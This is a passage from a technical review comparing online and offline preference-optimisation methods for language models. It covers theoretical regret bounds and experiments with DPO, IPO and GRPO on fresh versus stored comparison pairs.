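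The theorem's actual threshold in this example is far larger, because the theorem guarantees an accurate θ and not just a high J. The best policy almost never writes B, so its samples contain almost no information about the exact reward gap. A learner could reach nearly the best J long before it met the theorem's condition.

A second algorithm from the same paper also removes the dependence on C by using an optimal design, a fixed distribution that minimises the worst-case uncertainty of the predictions. Half of each batch comes from this distribution and half from the current policy. Two rounds are then enough, with batches of order dR²/ε² for d features. A developer could prepare the fixed half before training, but would have to solve a design problem for every prompt over all its possible responses, which seems impractical for full-length text.

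### Greedy sampling under a KL penalty

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, also prove a guarantee without a bonus. Their learner fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far and computes the best policy for that reward model under the KL penalty. It then draws one response from this policy and one from the reference. "Greedy" means that it trusts the fitted rewards as they are. Its regret is at most of order

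e^(1/β) · d · log T,

where d is the eluder dimension, a measure of how often a new pair can be surprising given the earlier ones.

Two properties of the KL penalty make this possible. First, as in the local-coverage result for RLHF, bounded rewards limit how far any candidate for the best policy can move from the reference. For rewards between 0 and 1, a candidate's probabilities differ from the reference's by at most a factor of e^(1/β) in either direction, so samples from the reference cover every candidate to some degree. Second, the shortfall in J is at most 1/β times an average squared reward error, so halving the errors divides this bound by four. Without a KL penalty, standard lower bounds on regret grow as √T.

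The factor e^(1/β) is 2.7 for β = 1, about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 2.7 × 10^43 for β = 0.01. The counterexample does not contradict the theorem, because staying at the reference policy for 134,000 rounds gives a regret of about 50,000, far below the bound at β = 0.01. In simulations with six responses, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than optimistic methods, but they used β = 1, where poor coverage is hardly a problem.

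Their offline theorem depends on precision in the same way. The number of comparisons sufficient for a shortfall of s in J is about 1/s, multiplied by e^(2/β) and by a factor for how well the stored pairs cover the reference policy. This agrees with the C/ε² result, because the shortfall grows with the square of the distance ε. Fast offline guarantees therefore exist, and the advantage of online data is a smaller factor multiplying 1/s.

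### Learning only which response is best

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gets a stronger result for a less demanding measure, temperature-zero regret. This measure scores only the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest and ignores how the policy spreads its probability over the rest. For greedy online learning, total temperature-zero regret stays below a fixed limit regardless of the number of rounds. For offline learning on the reference policy's pairs, expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

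The main condition is that, for every reward function in the class, the best response's reward must exceed that of every other response the reference model could generate by at least a fixed margin. This is demanding because a language model can generate many near-copies of any answer. Kang defends the condition by arguing that people can't reliably distinguish responses with nearly equal rewards.

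The fixed limit can also be enormous. For rewards between −1 and 1, the online bound contains a factor of e^(8/β), which is about 5 × 10^34 at β = 0.1. The offline bound lacks this factor because its pairs already come from the reference. So these theorems are not evidence that online data are better.

Kang extends the online result to DPO using the argument behind the equivalence theorem. When the policy and reward classes match, the DPO and reward-model losses are equal on every possible history of comparisons, so minimising either loss exactly gives the same policies if both methods break ties in the same way. Kang adds that this is "not a claim that arbitrary approximate implementations return identical iterates".

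The qualification matters more online than offline, because two optimisers that stop at slightly different points will sample different responses, and their next datasets will then differ. Kang's simulation can't show how far they would diverge, because its DPO curves are the reward-model runs relabelled as DPO.

### When no reward function exists

If people's preferences don't fit any reward function, the guarantee has to be stated in terms of the preference game from the analysis of online IPO. A policy's gap in this game is ½ minus its payoff against the opponent that does best against it, and the equilibrium policy has a gap of zero. In the rock-paper-scissors example with 90% preferences, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the uniform policy has a gap of zero, and a policy that always writes A has a gap of 0.40.

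Wu and colleagues compare their result for this setting with a method based on optimism that Ye and colleagues analysed in 2024. Its second policy, the enhancer, picks responses whose comparison with the first policy's responses is most uncertain. About 1/s² comparisons are enough for a gap of s, but the enhancer is hard to compute, and in practice a tournament among several sampled responses is used instead. Wu and colleagues show that about 1/s comparisons are enough with greedy sampling, again with a factor that is exponential in 1/β.

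This guarantee doesn't extend to the IPO rounds that cycled. In each round, the greedy learner fits a model of the preferences between all pairs of responses and computes that model's equilibrium. With an accurate model, it would reach the uniform policy directly in the rock-paper-scissors example. IPO instead fits win rates against the current sampler's responses. The theorem also assumes that the class of preference models contains the true one and that the learner can solve the fitted game exactly, which is a difficult optimisation problem for a language model.

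### What a matched offline loss could supply

Some of these conditions concern only the loss and the optimiser, so an offline loss could meet them too. It can be convex for linear softmax policies, keep the original reference, use bounded log-ratios and have an exact minimiser that the trainer can find. If it matches the online loss for every policy in the class, the two losses have the same minimisers on that data.

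Whether realisability and the Bradley–Terry model hold depends on the policy class and the annotators, respectively, so matching two losses doesn't affect whether they hold. If either assumption fails, it fails for both online and offline methods, although the consequences can differ.

No offline loss can supply labels for responses missing from its data. In the counterexample, suppose that β = 0.01, the stored dataset contains only B, and A's reward could be either 1 or 0. The dataset is the same in both cases, so any offline method returns the same policy. A policy that always writes B falls 0.375 short of the best J if A's reward is 1, and one that always writes A falls 0.625 short if A's reward is 0. The best compromise writes A about 37% of the time and still falls about 0.23 short in the worse case. About 45 labelled comparisons of A with B would identify the better response with 95%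 reliability.

Stored data can be good enough if they cover the responses that the best policy generates. The offline theorems then apply without any comparison with an online loss.

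## Experiments that change the data source and keep the loss

The simplest test of whether fresh pairs matter is to train one model twice with the same loss, once on stored pairs and once on its own new responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this with the IPO loss in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side answers from Chat Arena.

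An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled every stored pair and replaced human annotators for the rest of the experiment. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those pairs. The online runs trained a preference model of the same size on the same pairs, then used it to label new responses from the policy. Both the offline and online runs therefore got all their feedback from the same stored comparisons, as in the equivalence theorem of Swamy and colleagues.

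Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy that has moved further from it may score higher just from being optimised more. They scored each policy by its win rate against a fixed strong policy on 2,048 prompts, with the 11-billion-parameter model as judge. They tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline runs but only one configuration online, so the tuning favoured offline training. Online training still generally produced higher win rates at the same KL. Its best win rate was higher than the best offline one on all four datasets, by a wide margin for summaries and helpfulness and a smaller one for the other two.

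### Replaying an online run

Online training might do better because it samples from many successive versions of the policy and so covers more responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair and its label from an online run, then trained a new policy on that data.

Replaying the recorded batches in their original order reproduces the online run. The replay starts from the same weights and uses the same batches, so every update is the same, and its training statistics matched the online run's to within about 0.1% for most of the run. The replay generates no text, but it still follows the frozen-sampler gradient because each batch was sampled from the policy the replay has reached at that step.

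They then shuffled the record. Shuffling doesn't change which pairs the dataset contains, so the average loss over the dataset is the same function of θ, with the same gradient at every θ. But on most of the datasets, training on the shuffled record was little better than ordinary offline training and well short of online training. Exactly matching the loss and its gradient on a fixed dataset was therefore not enough to produce the same policy. Each update uses only one batch, and after shuffling, the batch at step 3,000 no longer contains what the policy generates at step 3,000.

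*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* gives a rule for a single DPO step that helps explain why the data source matters. If responses share no parameters, the step raises a response when its true chance of beating the responses it is paired with exceeds the chance the policy implies. In the earlier case where stored pairs reversed the step, response B wins 42% of comparisons against the policy's own responses and 58% against the stored ones. The untrained policy implies 50%, so the step lowers B on fresh pairs and raises it on stored ones.

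Performance stayed level with a little shuffling and dropped only when the order became much more random, which fits the earlier analysis of how often to refresh the data.

The result had exceptions. On Chat Arena, training on the shuffled record came close to online training. It matched online training when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that trains the policy to imitate the winner of each pair, without using the loser. With policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed on two of three tasks, while the gap for the original stored pairs narrowed more slowly. Order therefore seems to matter most for small models and for losses that lower the probability of one response while raising that of another.

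### Better data from a better policy

Tang and colleagues also tested whether poor stored responses could be the explanation. They had the final online policy write both responses in each pair, had the 11-billion-parameter model label them, and trained a policy offline on these pairs. That policy improved only slightly on the starting model, although a much stronger policy had written the responses.

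They call this a case that existing theory fails to predict, because they read the theory as promising an improvement over whichever policy wrote the data. IPO's optimum promises less. It maximises the win rate against the data source minus β times the KL from the reference, so its win rate against the source is at least

½ − β · (KL of the source − KL of the trained policy),

with both KLs measured from the reference. At β = 0.1, the bound reaches zero once the source is 5 further from the reference than the trained policy. A source that has trained online for 4,000 steps could easily be that far away.

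Pairs with at least one response from the starting model, or a similar model, worked better than pairs from two later policies. Making the two responses more different didn't help by itself. One would expect this if the early updates matter, since stored pairs from the starting model give the same expected first update as fresh ones.

### Good classifiers that write worse responses

A policy can also act as a classifier by predicting that the response with the higher log-probability ratio against the reference is the preferred one. On the stored pairs, the offline policies were right 60–70% of the time. The online policies were right less than half the time, yet they wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

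If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best policy under J classifies every pair correctly and also writes good responses. Other policies can do one well without the other. The earlier example can illustrate this if the stored pairs compare only B with C. Its three responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 0.5 and −1, with a uniform reference and β = 1.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Ranks B above C? | DPO loss on stored pairs | Expected reward | J |
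|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.008, 0.012) | No | 0.842 | 0.972 | −0.015 |
| (0.10, 0.50, 0.40) | Yes | 0.628 | −0.050 | −0.205 |

The first policy ranks the stored pair incorrectly, but it almost never writes either response. The second has a lower loss but writes the worst response 40% of the time. A low loss on stored pairs shows that the policy orders those pairs well, but it is weak evidence about which responses the policy will write. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes the related claim that online variants expose ranking failures that are less visible with fixed comparisons.

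Tang and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends only on the sign of the margin, not the loss. They also found that the probability of the stored winners fell in every run, and fell most offline, so the offline policies had mostly learned to lower the probability of the losers even more. No policy, online or offline, classified its own samples significantly better than chance, which suggests that all were far from the optimum that the equivalence theorems describe.

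### How fresh the pairs need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues directly varied how fresh the training data was by changing s, the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and on real user prompts from WildChat. For the mathematics problems, a program checked each answer, and each DPO pair contained one correct and one incorrect response. For the WildChat prompts, a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and each pair contained the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones.

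The starting model generated the offline pairs, and the same checker or reward model labelled the pairs at every value of s. The study therefore tests drift more cleanly than a comparison with a dataset from other models would. It also includes GRPO, which compares each response's reward with its group's average instead of using pairs.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
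|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The first two columns are accuracies after training on mathematics. The other three are scores on open-ended prompts after training on WildChat, with an earlier GPT-4 model as the AlpacaEval judge.

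Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and AlpacaEval. Occasionally refreshing the generator recovered nearly all of the rest, but the necessary frequency depended on the task. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates was enough. On WildChat, that interval was too unstable with the settings used, and the successful runs refreshed every 5 or 10 updates. Those runs had only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates would have meant about three passes over the data between refreshes.

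The results are less clearly tied than the table may suggest. On Math500, the standard errors are about 1.2 points, so the scores for s = 100 and s = 1 could differ by around three points in either direction. Those errors come from sampling 50 answers per problem, not from repeated training runs. On Arena-Hard, s = 10 is level with online DPO when the earlier GPT-4 is the judge but seven points behind when GPT-4o is.

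Lanchantin and colleagues either kept the reference model fixed or updated it together with the generator. In online training on mathematics, keeping it fixed raised the risk that responses would become very short and accuracy would drop. When they updated it, they were no longer optimizing J with its original penalty, so part of the benefit of frequent syncing could come from the changing reference.

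*Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026), which trains a model to design proteins, cites the study as showing that semi-online training is "as effective as pure online training" and builds its method on that finding. The experiments support the finding for scores on the tasks tested. The tolerable interval differed between mathematics and chat, so there is no particular reason to expect either value to carry over to proteins.

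### How much of the gap comes from a separate judge

Unlike offline DPO, online and iterative methods usually also use a separate preference model to label the new responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) argues that this model explains a substantial part of the gap.

The experiments used single-turn dialogues from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with about 4,700 training prompts. A 7-billion-parameter reward model relabelled the pairs and later evaluated the results. The policies were Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Iterative DPO first trained a preference model on the stored pairs, initialized from the same checkpoint as the policy. In each of three rounds, the policy then generated eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts, and the preference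 model selected the best and worst for DPO. Iterative DPO beat offline DPO at both sizes, although all its feedback came from the same stored labels.

The separate preference model was the better judge. It matched the true preference probabilities more closely than the reward implied by a DPO policy, and it was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. Zhang and colleagues' method, DP3O, passes this knowledge to the policy without generating anything. It keeps the stored pairs but mixes each recorded label with the preference model's estimate p̂ of the chance that the recorded winner is better. The weight on the winner's score minus the loser's becomes

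β · ( α + (1 − α)·p̂ − σ(m) ),

where α is the share given to the recorded label. With α = 1 this is ordinary DPO. With α = 0, p̂ = 0.8 and a margin of 0.4, the weight is 0.2β instead of 0.4β, and it reaches zero when the policy also implies 80%.

| Method (Pythia 2.8B) | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against preferred stored responses | Average | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
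| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 63.3% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 2.67 |

DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO but 68% more than plain DPO. It performed nearly as well as iterative DPO when compared against the starting model, but scored eight points lower when compared against the preferred stored responses. On average, it closed half the gap between plain DPO and iterative DPO, though Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to iterative DPO's.

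Another test comes closer to separating the effect of the judge from that of the fresh responses. Iterative DPO had an average win rate of 66.8% when the policy's own implied reward chose the pairs, compared with 72.7% when the separate model chose them. Fresh responses with the weaker judge therefore account for about 3.5 points of the 9.4-point gap between offline and iterative DPO, and the better judge adds about 5.9. The split might differ if the changes were made in the other order, because a good judge may be more useful when there are new responses to judge. Each win rate also has a sampling error of up to about one point, given roughly 2,500 test prompts.

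If p̂ is exactly right, DP3O has the same expected gradient on the stored pairs as DPO, because recorded labels average to the same probabilities. DP3O's gain therefore doesn't come from following the online gradient more closely. Estimated probabilities are less noisy than individual labels, which can reduce overfitting on a small dataset. Half of the gap in scores can evidently close without any change to the responses in the data.

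Zhang and colleagues attribute the better judge's advantage to the form of the two models. In one test, they assigned random labels to the training pairs. Over three passes, DPO memorised nearly all the labels, while the separate preference model stayed at chance. They conclude that DPO can represent more preference functions and so needs more data. But the test measures only what each model learned under particular settings, which may be less than it could represent. DPO's margin sums log-ratios over hundreds of tokens, so a small change in the weights may change the margin much more than it changes a single reward score.

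The main comparison has a similar weakness. Swamy and colleagues describe the learning rate and batch size as equal across experiments, but their appendix lists a learning rate ten times as high for the preference model as for the policy, and a batch twice as large. These differences may explain some of the preference model's accuracy. However, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also finds that the two kinds of model generalise differently. It argues, though, that the difference in accuracy isn't caused by writing being harder than judging, which is the explanation Swamy and colleagues favour for the gap between DPO and RLHF.

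Training on fresh responses can be worse than training on stored ones if the judge is poor. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the stored labels, iterative DPO still had a higher average win rate than offline DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%, but DP3O beat both with 59.6%. When they flipped 45%, an 80–20 preference became 53–47. Offline DPO's average win rate was then 37.6%, while iterative DPO's fell to 19.3% in the first round and 11.3% by the third.

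### Stable and moving targets

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, looked at gradients instead of scores. They trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback with offline DPO and with online PPO. They then collected each trained model's answers to a separate set of questions and asked whether earlier updates had been heading towards those answers. At each checkpoint, they computed

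G = (gradient of the training loss) · (gradient of the negative log-likelihood of the final answers).

To first order, a gradient descent step of size η lowers the negative log-likelihood of the final answers by ηG, so the step makes those answers more likely if G is positive.

For DPO, G stayed clearly positive throughout, so the updates kept pointing towards roughly the same target. For PPO, G stayed close to zero and slightly negative. Wang and colleagues interpret this as exploration, in which the target moves as the policy finds new responses. Tang and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation for why their online policies classified stored pairs so badly, which is that the sampling distribution changes before the policy has learned to classify any one version of it.

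A stable target can still be a poor one. In DPO, the part of the gradient that lowers the probability of rejected responses worked against the final answers early in training, and the part that raises the probability of preferred responses did so after about step 5,500. Removing either part while it seemed unhelpful made the model worse or training less stable.

The measurement also has limits. G depends on the lengths of the two gradients and the angle between them, so a value near zero need not mean that they are at right angles. The calculation ignores the Adam optimiser's rescaling, and the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for DPO and 400 for PPO. If G were negative at every PPO step, the first-order formula would imply that the final answers became less likely throughout training, which is hard to reconcile with the trained model giving those answers. The measurement probably missed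 something important, either between checkpoints or in the terms that the formula omits.

More importantly, DPO and PPO differ in their losses, rewards and treatment of individual tokens, as well as in their data. The experiment also compares each method's gradients with that method's own final answers. The result describes two training procedures, so it can't isolate the effect of fresh data on a single loss.

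### Weighing the explanations

In Tang and colleagues' study, the same preference model labelled the pairs in the online and shuffled runs. Lanchantin and colleagues also used one judge for their online and offline runs, so a difference in judges can't explain the gap in either study. In both, the gap depended on whether the policy received feedback on responses it was currently writing. That fits the shrinking-region argument in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*.

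The judge explains a good deal in Zhang and colleagues' study, where iterating with a weaker judge recovered little more than a third of the gap. The findings are compatible if fresh sampling determines which responses get feedback and the judge determines whether that feedback is right. The results with noisy labels fit this account, because the policy still received feedback on its own responses, but that feedback was mostly noise.

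Liu and colleagues, who proposed Humanline, write that recent work agrees online training can reach higher scores, though it requires more computing and is less stable. The size of the advantage depends on the loss, the size of the model, the task and the judge. The experiments with Pythia and the older T5X models in particular may not predict the gap for much larger models.

### Why equal scores don't show equal training

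Only Wang and colleagues measured gradients. Tang and colleagues measured win rates, KL, classification accuracy and log-probabilities; Lanchantin and colleagues measured scores, entropy and response length; and Zhang and colleagues measured win rates, rewards and the accuracy of the judges. None of the four studies compared the gradients on stored and fresh pairs for the same checkpoint and loss. Where their offline or semi-online runs match online runs, they match in results.

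Similar scores are little evidence of similar gradients. In Lanchantin and colleagues' table, GRPO and online DPO scored 58.1% and 58.7% on Math500, although GRPO learns from the rewards of a whole group and online DPO learns from a single pair. When Tang and colleagues replayed their online data in the original order, small hardware-related numerical differences between the runs made the loss curves visibly different by the end, but the two policies performed about equally well.

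Models with similar scores on one benchmark can still differ greatly in what they have learned. Lanchantin and colleagues trained one model with online DPO on WildChat alone and another on WildChat and mathematics together. With GPT-4o as the judge, the first model scored 62.8% on AlpacaEval and the second scored 65.6%. On Math500, the first scored 35.0%, down from 47.4% before training, and the second scored 57.3%.
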